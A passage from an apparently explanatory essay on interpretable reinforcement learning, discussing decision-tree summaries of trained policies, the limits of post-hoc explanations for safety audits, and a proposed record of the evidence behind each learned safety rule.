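The model that agreed less often earned more than four times as much reward. A few wrong actions at critical moments can ruin a landing, while many others make no difference. The network must also have performed poorly, since an imperfect copy earned nearly twice as much reward.

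On Ms. Pac-Man, decision trees almost matched the reward of two of the trained networks. But the trees' inputs were 16 numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen, so a typical condition is that feature 13 is at most 0.81. People can follow such a tree to its answer without knowing what its conditions mean. Qian and colleagues also had 50 people work out a tree's choices and rate their trust in it. That tests whether people can apply a rule, but not whether they can notice that it is wrong.

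Trees can also be too large to read. One tree in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) had 1,024 endpoints and earned 89.8% of the original policy's reward. Cutting it to 887 endpoints lowered that share to 86.2%, and 887 is still far too many for a person to check. The researchers say user studies are needed to show whether smaller trees help people.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that a summary meant to explain a model can agree closely with it and still hide its biases. In a study, such summaries led domain experts to trust a model that they should not have trusted.

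*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can produce scientific knowledge if researchers state their limits and test them against evidence. A biologist can use a rough summary of a network to form a hypothesis about a disease, then test it in the laboratory, so it matters less whether the summary describes the network correctly. A safety auditor needs to know about the network itself, because it will control the robot. She can use a summary to identify possible problems and then test for them.

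An engineer can make the summary safer to use by measuring how often it agrees with the network, separately for steps the network forbids and steps close to the boundary. If the network is small and has named inputs, a solver can search for a situation where the two disagree. The engineer can also discard the network and enforce the readable rules instead. People can then read the exact rules being enforced, but she has to run new safety tests, because the network's safety record doesn't apply to these rules.

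### A record of evidence for each rule

Even a perfectly readable rule does not reveal why the algorithm learned it. The doorway rule in the hospital is as clear as the 2-metre rule, but the porters may have walked briskly through doorways only because they had no reason to stop. An engineer who could see the evidence behind each rule would know which of the two to drop when they conflict. With invented numbers, the record might look like this:

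| Evidence | 2-metre rule | Doorway rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps in which the rule applied | 4,000 | 300 |
| Of these, steps in which breaking it would have saved time | 3,000 | 0 |
| Recorded steps that broke it | 0 | 0 |
| Runs by an unconstrained learner that broke it | 85% | 0% |
| Another rule that fits equally well | The same limit at 2.2 metres | No limit in doorways |

The porters never broke either rule, but they only ever gave something up to follow the 2-metre rule. There is therefore no evidence for the doorway rule, although counting violations alone would make the two rules look equally well supported. Deleting the doorway rule removes the contradiction that the solver found.

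Some methods already collect part of this record. The counts that Baert and colleagues use to prune clauses, and the scores that Cho and colleagues use to rank formulas, would be just as useful to an auditor. However, Baert and colleagues check short clauses first and favour them, so when a step violates both a short clause and a long one, the long clause's count may be too low.

A good record of a rule would also include the number of runs that only that rule forbids. The redundant 1-metre rule might forbid many of the learner's runs, but its count would be zero because the 2-metre rule forbids them all too. The record should also include the number of different people and tasks the evidence came from, since 3,000 steps by one cautious porter may reflect a personal habit. If the rule depends on braking or steering, the record should identify the machine.

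The record should include the features that the algorithm considered and any that always occurred together. For example, if the record showed that yellow signs always appeared with wet floors, the engineer would know which demonstration to ask for next.

A single network has no separate rules to attach such a record to. An engineer can still look up the evidence for one verdict by finding the most similar recorded steps and checking whether the experts ever had a reason to go there. She would have to repeat this for each verdict she wanted to check, whereas a rule's record covers every case the rule decides.
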